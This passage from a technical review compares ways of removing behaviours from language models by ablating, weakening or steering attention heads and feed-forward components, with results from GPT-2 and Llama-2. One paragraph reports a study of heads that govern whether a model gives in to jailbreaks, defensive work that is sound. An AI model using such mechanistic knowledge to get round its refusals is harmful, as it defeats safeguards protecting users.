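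The masks for inducing and suppressing the behaviour shared only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads. This is well above the 5 to 8 expected by chance, but about half the heads that could switch the behaviour on were not in the set that best switched it off. This fits Li and colleagues' distinction between components that are sufficient for a behaviour and those that are necessary for it. The comparison is imperfect because Zou and colleagues also controlled the attention of some later heads while training one of the masks. Still, someone who wants to remove a behaviour should train the mask on removal.

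The same study shows that whether a joint search is worthwhile depends on how many heads are involved. Zou and colleagues ablated one head at a time to find the heads that determine which position the model names. One or two heads in a single layer stood out, while most others had almost no effect. For the gate heads, even jointly chosen sets needed more than 16 heads before their effect was clearly different from that of random sets in all three models. They searched only attention heads and left feed-forward layers to future work, so a smaller set that mixes the two may exist.

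### Concentrating a behaviour before cutting it

All these methods search a model as it is. Senthil Kumar's method, published in August 2026, first trains the model so that fewer connections carry the behaviour. It works on edges, with each head and each whole feed-forward layer as a component, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by an estimate of how much each one matters.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%, so that they carry signals from an altered prompt.
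3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 0.05 and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, has risen by no more than 5% on a mixed set of other prompts. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four abilities in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters: IOI, subject-verb agreement, copying repeated tokens, and completing the documentation of Python functions. In 30 of the 32 cases, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the strongest standard search of the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same loop without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

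Before condensation, removing a single edge rarely lowered accuracy much. In circuits from the unchanged models with similar accuracy, the median share of edges whose removal alone lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 was 0.0%. After condensation, the median was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task, and it was 100% in circuits of eight edges or fewer. Testing edges one at a time would therefore find almost nothing in a typical circuit from an unchanged model.

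Most condensed circuits still contain many edges that look unimportant on their own. Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of edges in 48 of them and found at least one interacting pair in each, even in circuits with only three edges. Of the 19 circuits small enough to test exhaustively, 11 contained no smaller set that worked equally well. In the worst of the other eight, the procedure had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

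Re-ranking the edges after each cut was essential for keeping very small circuits accurate, just as greedy selection benefits from re-testing after each addition. For circuits of 16 edges or fewer, the full procedure kept a median accuracy of 0.965. Ranking the edges once and cutting straight to the same size gave a median accuracy of 0.026, even after further training of the adapter.

The test most relevant to removal is the opposite one, in which Senthil Kumar cut the condensed circuit and left every other edge in place. Median accuracy on IOI fell from 0.99 to 0.52, about the level of guessing, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. On the copying task it fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but the model may not have lost the ability to copy. The cut edges carried signals from a prompt in which a different word was repeated, so the model may have copied that word instead. A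 zero ablation, or a check of what the model answered, would help settle this.

Senthil Kumar tested only abilities that people want to keep, so it is unclear how well condensing an unwanted behaviour and then cutting its few remaining edges would remove it. The training itself also makes models worse at predicting text, even before any edges are cut. With every edge restored, the adapted models had a median 9% higher perplexity on Wikipedia text not used in the procedure, and 1.7 times the original in the worst case. Their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

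## Choosing how to switch the components off

After choosing the components, someone removing a behaviour still has to decide what replaces each component's output and which later components receive the replacement, whether to remove the contribution fully or only weaken it, and at which token positions to do so. Depending on these choices, switching off the same heads and feed-forward layers can end the behaviour or leave it almost unchanged.

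### Cutting 12 edges in GPT-2 Small

The toxic-text trial by Li and colleagues dates from 2023 and used a model that was already old, but it is a clear worked example of these choices. In their graph of GPT-2 Small, the search could cut connections to and from both heads and feed-forward layers. Each edge e has a mask value w_e, and the component at its far end receives

w_e · (sender's own output) + (1 − w_e) · (replacement value)

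An edge with w_e = 1 is intact and one with w_e = 0 is cut. (Yan and colleagues number their masks the other way round.) All edges start at 1, and gradient descent then adjusts the mask to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ(t) · R

where L is the model's loss. The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, for which they used 10,000 samples of web pages. The second rewards it for predicting toxic text badly. The toxic examples came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, and an automatic scorer had rated each above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. The weight α was 0.2 when the replacement value was zero and 0.15 when it was the sender's average output.

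R is a penalty on cutting edges, and its weight, λ(t) = (t − 20)/10,000, grows during training. When t is below 20 the weight is negative, so the term rewards cutting. By t = 120 each fully cut edge adds a penalty of 0.01, and the search restores any edge whose removal doesn't improve the other two terms by at least that much. Li and colleagues found that with this schedule the search first removed the behaviour and then reduced the number of cuts. At the end they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1. (The paper gives R for this trial as the sum of the mask values, which would reward cutting. According to a footnote, R should discourage cutting, so the intended penalty is presumably the sum of 1 − w_e.)

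The search cut 12 of the 11,611 edges when the replacement values were zeros and 84 when they were averages. The next table compares the two resulting models with the original model and with versions of it retrained in three ways. Joint fine-tuning adjusts all the weights using the first two terms of the same objective. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Gradient ascent trains the model only for high loss on toxic text. A classifier scored the toxicity of each model's completions from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those for which the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

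| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges zeroed | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges averaged | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
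| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Both small cuts made the completions clearly less toxic and barely harmed the model's predictions on web text, but neither eliminated the toxicity. The fall from 0.944 to 0.567 on the worst prompts may overstate the method's effect, because Li and colleagues picked those prompts after the original model had scored badly on them. If the completions involved random sampling, a second run of the unchanged model would probably have scored below 0.944 too. The 28% fall across all toxic prompts, from 0.453 to 0.328, doesn't have this problem. The 84-edge cut achieved a 38% fall.

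Neither cut removed the behaviour by the paper's formal definition, which requires high loss on the unwanted text. Loss on toxic text rose by only 0.07 with 12 edges cut and fell slightly with 84. The edited models' output was less toxic, but they could predict toxic text about as well as before. Task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more than the 12-edge cut did, although the paper claims that the cut beat task arithmetic on every measure.

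Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity and left loss on ordinary web text slightly lower than before. The damage appeared only when toxic text came before the web text, where loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402. That increase means the probability of the right next token fell by a factor of about 16 on average. The fine-tuned model may have learned to predict badly whenever the preceding text is toxic, rather than learning not to write insults. If so, some of its very low toxicity scores could come from incoherent completions.

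Memorisation can't have been the main problem with fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model's toxicity was also close to zero on new prompts. Li and colleagues had expected memorisation to be a weakness because ordinary web text contains some toxic passages, which the objective trains the model to keep predicting. A model with millions of adjustable weights could satisfy both terms of the objective by memorising the toxic examples it was shown. A mask is much less able to do this because it can only cut existing connections.

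The trial doesn't show that the cut had to involve both attention heads and feed-forward layers. Of the 11,611 edges, 1,818 (about 16%) begin or end at a feed-forward layer, so 12 edges picked at random would include about two of them. The paper shows the 12 chosen edges in a diagram but doesn't list them, and it reports no search restricted to attention heads.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues got much closer to full removal, but on a far simpler network, a digit classifier with one hidden layer. Given 30 examples of the digit 3, the search cut 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new 3s fell from near-perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while accuracy on other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. The penalty was the sum of √(1 − w_e), which is 1.41 for two half-cut edges but 1 for one fully cut edge, so the mask tends to cut edges fully or leave them intact.

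### What to put in a component's place

Zeros remove a constant push towards answer A, which an average over multiple-choice questions would leave in place, but they can also disrupt later components. Suppose a head always raises the logit of A by between 9 and 11, depending on the question. If later components have never received anything below 9 from this head, zero is an extreme value for them, and they may respond in ways unrelated to the missing information. Li and colleagues made this point and argued that an average better represents the absence of information. Their results don't show which replacement is better for removing a behaviour, because the two masks differed in α and in the number of edges as well as in the replacement value.

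*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two reasons why an ablation makes a model worse. One is deletion, in which later components lose information they need. The other is spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later components. It may make the model treat the input as a different input, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components, so that later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training.

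They proposed choosing the replacement value that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M with the component's output set to a, M intact)

where L here measures how far the changed model's predictions are from the intact model's. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A replacement drawn at random does the average damage of all the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson started from the component's average output and improved it by gradient descent.

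Among all the attention heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Small, replacing the median component's output with a* did 11.1% as much damage on the IOI task as replacing it with zeros, 17.7% as much as using its output on a random other prompt, and 33.0% as much as using its average output. Most of the damage measured by the usual ablations in this model therefore seems to come from spoofing. The figure was much higher, at 88.9%, when the comparison was with the component's output on the same sentence with different names. Such a prompt keeps most of the text the same, so the replaced output rarely conflicts with the information from other components.

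Less spoofing should mean that removing a behaviour does less damage to everything else the model does. But the optimal constant can't be used unchanged for this purpose, because Li and Janson chose it to preserve the model's predictions on the inputs being studied. If those inputs are multiple-choice questions, the best constant for the head above is a push towards A of roughly 10, which preserves the preference that the ablation was meant to remove. To remove the preference, one would have to choose the constant to preserve predictions on other text, such as ordinary web pages, and then check the effect on multiple-choice questions.

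One could also learn the constants together with the mask, using the objective from the toxic-text trial. Li and Janson learned both together to find circuits that preserve a task, but didn't try removing a behaviour. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, replacing everything outside the circuit with optimised constants gave predictions 62% closer to the intact model's than replacing it with averages. A term that rewards high loss on the unwanted text might also make the constants strongly suppress the behaviour rather than just stop contributing to it, much as Yan and colleagues' searches overshot on gender bias.

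Interchange ablation is less practical in a deployed model because it needs a second input for every prompt, one that matches the first except for the behaviour. Researchers can write such pairs for sentences with two names in them, but Li and Janson note that suitable pairs may be hard or impossible to find for more general behaviours. Replacing a component's output with zero or a fixed constant needs no second input, so it is easier to use on whatever text a user sends.

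An interchange can also make a removal look more thorough than it is. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested whether Pythia-2.8B could name which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the outputs of the whole model with averages, it chose correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the interchange had supplied the other athlete's sport. The model could still name sports, but it named the wrong one.

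### Whole components, single edges and token positions

Replacing a component's output affects everything that receives it. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer sends its output to 132 later heads, 12 feed-forward layers and the final output, so deleting it cuts 145 edges, twelve times as many as the zero-ablation search cut in total. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, so there is little to gain from cutting them separately.

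Cutting single edges is most useful when an early component serves several behaviours. It requires special code at run time but no change to the weights. The main drawbacks are a much larger search and a greater chance that the sender can still affect the output through edges that were not cut.

Ablating edges instead of whole components also changes the measured result. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues tested how well the known IOI circuit accounts for GPT-2 Small's answers by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one remained. The original study had reported 87%, using averages to ablate whole heads. When Miller's team ablated edges instead, the median was well over 100%, and a web post with the same title gives an average close to 150%. A score above 100% means that the rest of the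 model had been reducing the right name's lead.

The score also fell when outputs from other prompts replaced the averages, and when components were ablated at every token position instead of only at those named in the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. The comparison concerns what a circuit can do alone, so it doesn't directly measure how well removing the circuit works. But removal involves the same choices, so a claim that an ablation removed 87% of a behaviour could depend on them just as much.

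Whether an edge seems to matter can depend on the replacement. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they knew what each part did. The transformer computes what share of the characters so far are x, and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Cutting that edge with an interchange has no effect, because the replacement contains the same positions, but replacing it with zeros removes the position information and the transformer fails. For IOI, they recommend zeros for a researcher who wants to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and averages for one who wants only the mechanism for choosing between the names.

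Token positions matter for a similar reason. A head may support the unwanted behaviour at the last position and do useful work at earlier ones. Ablating it only at the last position would spare the useful work, but would miss anything the head contributes earlier that other heads carry forward. In a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Miller and colleagues found that restricting a published circuit to its stated positions had a large effect on its score. The low scores suggest that important computation happens at positions the circuit's description leaves out. An ablation limited to the stated positions might leave that computation intact.

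Token positions are also easier to specify in an experiment than in ordinary use. "The token after the options" is well defined when every test question has the same layout. Open-ended conversation has no fixed layout, and each newly generated token becomes the last position. The toxic-text trial avoided this problem by giving each edge one mask value for all positions.

Miller and colleagues also found that an average can be a poor description of most individual prompts. On IOI, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes arise when the intact model barely prefers the right name. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and ablation changes these leads to 1 and 0.5. The average lead falls from 2.05 to 0.75, which is 37% of its original value. But the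 percentages for the two prompts are 25% and 500%, which average 262.5%. The same ablation therefore appears to weaken the preference if the leads are averaged before the percentage is calculated, but to strengthen it if the percentages are averaged.

### Removing a contribution or weakening it

A component can be weakened instead of removed entirely. Multiplying its output by 0.5 halves its contribution, and multiplying by 0 removes it. Weakening should preserve more of the component's other functions and keep the inputs to later layers closer to those in training.

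In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared scaling the outputs of attention heads with setting them to zero. They studied heads that affect whether a model gives in to a jailbreak, a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's refusals. They screened heads by simple measures of their output, ablated the candidates on one set of prompts to find those that mattered most, and tested the chosen heads on new prompts. Scaling the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, as did a gentler intervention that changed how much the heads attended to certain tokens. Setting the outputs to zero reduced compliance with harmful requests much more, and behaviour on harmless requests stayed close to normal, although Gautam and colleagues still describe the ablation as a coarse edit.

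This may still be consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that later components respond roughly in proportion to the strength of an intervention. That finding implies that halving a head's output should have about half the effect of removing it. But Gautam and colleagues counted how often the model complied, and a count can hide a gradual change. Suppose the logit for complying is 2 higher than the logit for refusing, and the chosen heads add 3 to that difference. Halving their output reduces the difference to 0.5, and the model still complies. Removing their output reduces it to −1, and the model refuses. Only measuring the difference itself would show whether the heads' influence falls gradually. The comparison also somewhat favours full removal, because Gautam and colleagues used ablation to choose the heads. Only one of their three scaling factors weakened the heads' outputs, while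 the other two increased them.

Weakening may work better when it covers the whole set. In the invented backup case from earlier, A and M are each 3 and the score is max(A, M) − 2. Removing A completely leaves the score unchanged at 1, while weakening both by a third brings it to 0 and ends the behaviour. In the additive case, where the score is A + M − 2, both have to lose two thirds. Weakening both components partway can therefore work where removing one fails, but how much weakening is needed depends on how the components combine. Gautam and colleagues tested only heads, so their test doesn't show whether scaling heads and feed-forward layers in the same run would have worked better.

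A reasonable procedure is to run the chosen components at several strengths, such as 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and record the continuous score and the damage to other text at each. If the behaviour already disappears at 0.25, removing the components fully may do unnecessary damage to other text. If the score is still falling steeply at 0, the set is probably missing some components, and the next step is to look for them before trying a negative multiplier, which makes a component push the other way.

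### Steering attention and feed-forward outputs

Steering, an alternative to ablation, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. The vector is usually the average difference in that state between two conditions, scaled by a multiplier that sets its strength. Steering can oppose the behaviour even when the components that produce it are unknown, whereas ablation can only remove what a component contributes.

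Gautam and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, away from sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to agree with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. They first trained versions of the model to answer the same way with and without the suggestion. The steering vector was the average difference between a trained version and the original at the last token of the prompt. They added this vector to the original model's attention output in some runs and to its feed-forward output in others, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the suggested one changed.

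Gautam and colleagues then subtracted, at a later layer, everything the steering had changed in the residual stream, and almost all of the effect disappeared. They take this as evidence that the stream carries the effect. It does, but the architecture nearly guarantees this, because later layers read only from the stream.

In another, more informative test, they replaced the residual stream at a single layer of the original model with the stream from a trained version on the same prompt. At layer 26, this recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the trained model was right and the original had followed the wrong suggestion. Replacements at early layers recovered little. A change to the stream reaches every later head and feed-forward layer, so it can influence both kinds of component without requiring a choice of which ones to change. But this version of the method needs a trained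 model that already lacks the behaviour, and someone who has such a model could use it instead.

Gautam and colleagues steered attention and feed-forward outputs one at a time, so their runs didn't test whether steering both together works better. A fair test would need to control for total steering strength, because adding both vectors at full strength disturbs the model more than adding either alone and might work better only for that reason. Comparing both vectors at half strength with each alone at full strength would help separate the benefit of steering at two sites from the benefit of steering more strongly.

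## Attention-only, feed-forward-only and joint changes compared

A direct test of whether a joint change is worth the extra work compares three edited versions of one model, with changes to only the attention heads, only the feed-forward neurons, or both. The three versions must answer the same questions and be scored in the same way. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2 7B in 2024. The other experiments described here lack at least one of the three versions, so they are weaker evidence about joint changes, but some show how much changing heads alone can achieve.

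### Choosing components by their push towards a label

Zhou and colleagues wanted to stop Llama-2 7B from favouring certain labels when it classifies text. Each prompt contains one worked example per label, followed by a new item, such as a film review to mark "positive" or "negative". The label should depend only on the new item, but the model also favours some label words whatever the text is, and favours the label of the last example in the prompt.

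They applied the logit lens to the feed-forward value vectors and summed the logits for each label word to explain the preference for certain words. "Positive" had a higher total than "negative", "good" exceeded "bad" by a wider margin, and "disappointed" had a higher total than "satisfied". The model's predictions also tended to favour the higher-scoring word in each pair.

They traced the preference for the last example to attention heads such as head 29 in layer 16, which attended most to the last example even when they reversed the order of the examples. Head 19 in the same layer was useful because, for 35 of 40 reviews, it attended more to the example whose label was the right answer. Disabling the whole attention layer would have removed both heads.

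The UniBias method disables a component only if it meets three criteria. For a neuron with value vector v, g_j is the logit that v gives to label j, and k is how strongly the neuron fires on a given item.

- Relatedness: the sum of the g_j is above a threshold, so the neuron's output has something to do with the labels.
- Bias: the g_j differ enough from their average, so the neuron favours some labels over others.
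- Low variance: the standard deviation of k across items, divided by its mean, is below a threshold, so the neuron pushes about equally hard whatever the item is.

(The paper's formula for the bias criterion adds up signed deviations from the average, which always cancel to zero. The method presumably uses their sizes.)

Suppose a neuron favours "positive" and fires at 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.0 on four reviews. The ratio in the last criterion, standard deviation divided by mean, is about 0.02, so the neuron is a candidate for removal. Another neuron favours "positive" just as much but fires at 6, 0, 6 and 0. Its mean is also 3, but its ratio is 1. UniBias keeps this neuron, which may be responding to praise.

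The criteria for heads are the same, except that a head's output can change in direction as well as in strength. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the logit lens to each head's output at the last position and measure how much the label logits vary from item to item. The lens measures only direct effects, so the search could miss a component that causes the bias by influencing later components.

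To set the thresholds, they try many combinations on 20 labelled examples per label and keep the one that makes the model's average label logits most even, without considering accuracy. Using about 40 unlabelled examples per label instead worked roughly as well. They then set the chosen neurons' coefficients and the chosen heads' outputs to zero.

### Results on twelve datasets

The table gives Llama-2 7B's accuracy in percent. The bottom row is the simple average of the twelve datasets.

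| Dataset | Task | Unmodified | Neurons only | Heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews, 2 labels | 87.22 | 94.17 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, 3 labels | 53.83 | 54.59 | 52.83 | 54.97 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 50.00 | 50.88 | 52.76 | 53.71 |
| COPA | choosing the likelier cause or effect | 67.60 | 69.20 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
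| CR | product reviews, 2 labels | 91.54 | 92.57 | 91.49 | 92.61 |
| AGNews | news topics, 4 labels | 85.59 | 85.52 | 86.25 | 88.29 |
| MR | film reviews, 2 labels | 89.37 | 91.78 | 92.61 | 92.19 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another, 2 labels | 66.21 | 67.33 | 66.55 | 67.65 |
| SST-5 | film reviews, 5 labels | 46.97 | 47.09 | 52.68 | 53.79 |
| TREC | types of question, 6 labels | 72.92 | 73.04 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
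| ARC | science questions, options A to D | 51.90 | 51.92 | 53.00 | 53.10 |
| MMLU | exam questions, options A to D | 41.73 | 42.62 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| Mean | | 67.07 | 68.39 | 69.69 | 70.46 |

Changing heads and neurons together raised mean accuracy by 3.38 points, compared with 2.61 for heads alone and 1.32 for neurons alone. The joint version was best on ten of the twelve datasets. Neurons alone did better on COPA, and heads alone on MR.

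Many of these wins are small. On CR, TREC, ARC and MMLU, the joint version beat the better single-type version by less than 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues ran the joint version five times with different worked examples in the prompt, and its lead was larger than the standard deviation of those runs only on AGNews (2.04 points). The leads may be more reliable than this comparison suggests if every version received the same examples, but the paper doesn't report the spread for the single-type versions.

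Changing only heads worked better than changing only neurons on eight of the twelve datasets, but most of the advantage comes from SST-5 and TREC, which have the most labels and where disabling neurons did almost nothing. On the other ten datasets, changing heads was better by only 0.23 points on average. So changing only heads would have been a reasonable choice for this model, although it scored 0.77 points lower on average than changing both.

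### Whether the two gains add up

If the two changes worked independently, the joint gain would be 1.32 + 2.61 = 3.93 points. The measured gain was 3.38 points, a shortfall of 0.55 (an interaction of −0.55). The shortfall comes entirely from SST-2, where each change alone added about 7 points and the two together added 7.32. On the other eleven datasets, the sum of the separate gains averaged 3.02 points and the joint gain averaged 3.03.

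The close match on those eleven datasets is partly luck, because large interactions in opposite directions cancel out. On AGNews the joint gain was 2.11 points more than the sum of the separate gains, while on MR it was 2.83 points less. On MNLI, disabling heads alone lowered accuracy by 1 point and disabling neurons alone raised it by 0.76, yet disabling both raised it by 1.14. Someone who tested the heads first on MNLI might have decided against disabling them, although doing so did no harm when combined with disabling neurons and may have helped.

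The negative interaction on SST-2 may arise because either change alone corrects nearly all the reviews that the bias affected, leaving little for the second to improve. It therefore doesn't show that the heads and neurons work in series. Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds with a continuous score, the balance of the label logits, but report only accuracy for the three versions.

The joint version disables both kinds of component, but it also disables more components in total than the heads-only version. Disabling more heads might therefore have closed the 0.77-point gap. Testing this would require a heads-only version that disables as many components as the joint one or disturbs the residual stream by the same amount.

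### Simpler alternatives in the same model

Calibration leaves the network as it is and corrects the label probabilities afterwards. Zhou and colleagues tried three such methods on the same datasets. The best averaged 68.70%, slightly above the 68.39% from changing neurons only but below the results from changing heads only or both. Calibration could therefore give someone who only wants fairer labels about half the joint gain.

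Zhou and colleagues also got good results by disabling a fixed list of eight heads, all in layers 16 to 25, that their method had often selected. With the same eight heads disabled for six of the datasets, mean accuracy rose from 70.84% to 73.98%. The full method, which chooses heads and neurons separately for each prompt, reached 74.84%, so the fixed list gave almost four fifths of the gain. This may slightly overstate how well a fixed list works, because at least some of the searches that produced it used the same datasets.

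The joint version was also less sensitive than the unmodified model to how the prompt was written. Changing the examples, their order or the format shifted the unmodified model's accuracy by 8 to 26 points and the joint version's by less than 4. The paper doesn't give these figures for the attention-only and feed-forward-only versions, so it's unclear how much of the extra stability required both kinds of change.

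In Llama-2 13B, the joint version raised mean accuracy from 72.54% to 75.51%. Over two fifths of that gain came from COPA, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 83.2%. Zhou and colleagues compare attention-only, feed-forward-only and joint changes only in the 7B model, so their results can't show whether joint changes are more useful in larger models.

### Rewriting value vectors in GPT-2

In Llama-2 7B, heads mattered more than neurons on ARC and MMLU, the datasets closest to the preference for answer A. Li and Gao concluded the opposite for GPT-2. They edited both kinds of component in all four model sizes, but never in the same run, so they did not test a joint change.

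They found the value vectors to edit as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens to each feed-forward layer's output at the last position, and subtract the right letter's logit from A's. The layers with the largest gaps were layer 9 in GPT-2 Small, layer 20 in Medium, layer 34 in Large, and layers 37, 38 and 44 in XL.
2. Within those layers, take the ten neurons with the largest outputs, measured by |k| · ‖v‖.
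3. Keep the neurons that each favour A over the right letter by more than 4 logits.

They then changed one value vector at a time:

new v = v − u_A + 8 · u_c

where u_A and u_c are the unembedding vectors for A and for the correct letter. The edit weakens the neuron's push towards A and adds a much stronger push towards the correct answer.

For attention, they took a head that favours A and swapped its attention weights at the last position, so that the weight on "A" moved to the correct letter and the other way round. (The paper's equation swaps the two weighted contributions instead. That would do nothing, because the head adds them together, so the equation is presumably a slip.)

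The next table gives accuracy in percent on three of the five question sets, using the most effective of the listed edits for each model. The IOI questions turn the indirect-object sentences into a choice between A and B, with B always correct. CommonsenseQA has five options. Li and Gao kept only questions that the original model had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy before any edit was zero.

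| Model | IOI, value vector | IOI, head | ARC, value vector | ARC, head | CommonsenseQA, value vector | CommonsenseQA, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 99.4 | 92.5 | 56.8 | 24.3 | 26.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 0.4 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 3.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 |

Editing a single value vector made every model except GPT-2 Medium, three of the four, answer nearly every question correctly. Swapping attention in one head worked well only for the IOI questions in GPT-2 Medium. Neither method worked consistently better or worse as model size increased.

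These scores are much weaker evidence of where the preference comes from than they seem. The edit uses the correct answer, so a near-perfect score shows mainly that the neuron can promote an answer the researchers supplied. Adding 8 · u_c to the value vector adds 8k · ‖u_c‖² to the correct letter's logit, before the final normalisation. Any neuron that fires strongly enough at the last position could have the same effect, whether or not it helped cause the preference for A.

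Two further results support this reading. Neuron 788 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small mostly favours common words such as "and", "in" and "or", and Li and Gao flagged it as biased in only half of the cases, yet editing it still gave 100% accuracy on all five question sets. They also tried smaller multipliers for the correct letter while still subtracting u_A in full. For neuron 1853 in the same layer, which they flagged as biased in every case, accuracy on ARC fell from 98.7% with a multiplier of 6 to 63.9% with 4, 16.8% with 3 and 1.3% with 2, so subtracting one u_A did little by itself for that neuron. Li and Gao don't report an edit that only removes the push towards A, which would be the relevant test of removal.

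Both edits require a list of correct answers, which a deployed model doesn't have, so nobody could apply them as they stand. Adding one or two worked examples to the prompt doesn't require such a list, and in Li and Gao's tests it gave average accuracies of 23% to 47%, depending on the model and the number of examples.

The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven. Swapping attention weights only redistributes what one head already reads, whereas the value-vector edit adds a new term whose size the researchers choose. A swap in one head may have failed because the edit was weak, or because other heads still contributed to A's lead. A fairer comparison would first adjust the two edits to have the same direct effect on that lead.

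Li and Gao leave larger models, including Llama models of up to about 70 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models, to future work. They also ask why larger models would lose the preference for A, if they do. The results from Llama-2 7B suggest that the preference doesn't disappear just because a model is larger than GPT-2. But the kind of component that looked most important in GPT-2 was the less useful kind to change in Llama-2, so a list of components from one model family is a poor guide to which components to change in another.

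### Stereotypes and heads alone

Only attention heads move information between positions, which gives them an advantage as targets for removing behaviours tied to a particular word earlier in the prompt, such as stereotypes about a country.

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, disabled attention heads in five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to weaken national stereotypes, such as the idea that people from some country are always late. Stereotypes usually appear in a model's text only now and then, which makes their sources hard to find. The researchers therefore first added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only its vectors, on 500 short paragraphs that expressed one stereotype. The models then expressed the stereotype consistently when a prompt contained the token.

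To choose heads, the researchers compared the logits that each head gave to the stereotyped answer and to a neutral one. They set the outputs of the top 30 heads to zero, then replaced the invented token with real country names and tested the model on open-ended writing. Another language model rated each text from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotypical).

The average rating across the five models fell from 1.18 to 0.51. But this version also included a prompt to avoid stereotypes, which alone lowered the rating to 0.75. Disabling the heads therefore accounts for about a third of the total improvement, if the prompt's effect is counted first.

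A separate test left out the prompt and disabled only 12 heads per model, those that the search found with the invented token but missed without it. This lowered the average rating from 1.18 to 0.87, while disabling 12 random heads as a control lowered it to 1.03. Disabling random heads therefore produced nearly half of the fall on average, and more than three quarters of it in Llama-3.1-8B. The full set of 30 may work better, because this test excluded the heads that both searches had found.

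Islam and colleagues also tested whether the heads could produce the stereotype. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average rating was 1.34 for the original model and 2.00 with the invented token. When they copied the outputs of the 30 heads from runs with the token into the original model, the rating rose to 1.82, nearly three quarters of the way to 2.00. This is good evidence that the heads can carry a stereotype attached to a token, but the researchers had added that stereotype themselves.

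Disabling the heads lowered MMLU scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. A small drop is only weak evidence that the search picked the right heads, because many other choices might have done as little harm. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which most heads could be removed without severe damage. The remaining rating of 0.51 leaves room for improvement, but Islam and colleagues did not test whether changing feed-forward neurons would help.

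### Turning heads against a behaviour

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, got a much larger effect from only five heads. They represent a concept as a vector and score each head by the cosine similarity between its output and that vector, averaged over a set of relevant texts. The highest-scoring heads form what they call a module. To change the behaviour, they multiply the outputs of all those heads by a single number s.

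For one concept, answering in French, they took the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into features that people can often interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, five heads in the later layers stood out. With s = −1, the share of French answers to 3,188 French questions fell from 85.35% to 1.66%, and the model replied in English instead. Steering with the French feature itself, at the best strength found in a search, left 3.98% of the answers in French.

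The near-complete effect may depend on the multiplier of −1, which makes the five heads suppress French. Setting s to 0 would match the other experiments more closely and show how much of the French output disappears when the heads only stop contributing.

The method was less specific for "San Francisco". Multiplying that concept's five heads by −1 led the model to name New York City and London when asked for five cities in California. Su and colleagues suggest that the feature may combine several related ideas. Their method covers only attention heads, so their results don't show whether also changing feed-forward neurons would have allowed a gentler intervention.

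### Heads chosen from a mixed pool

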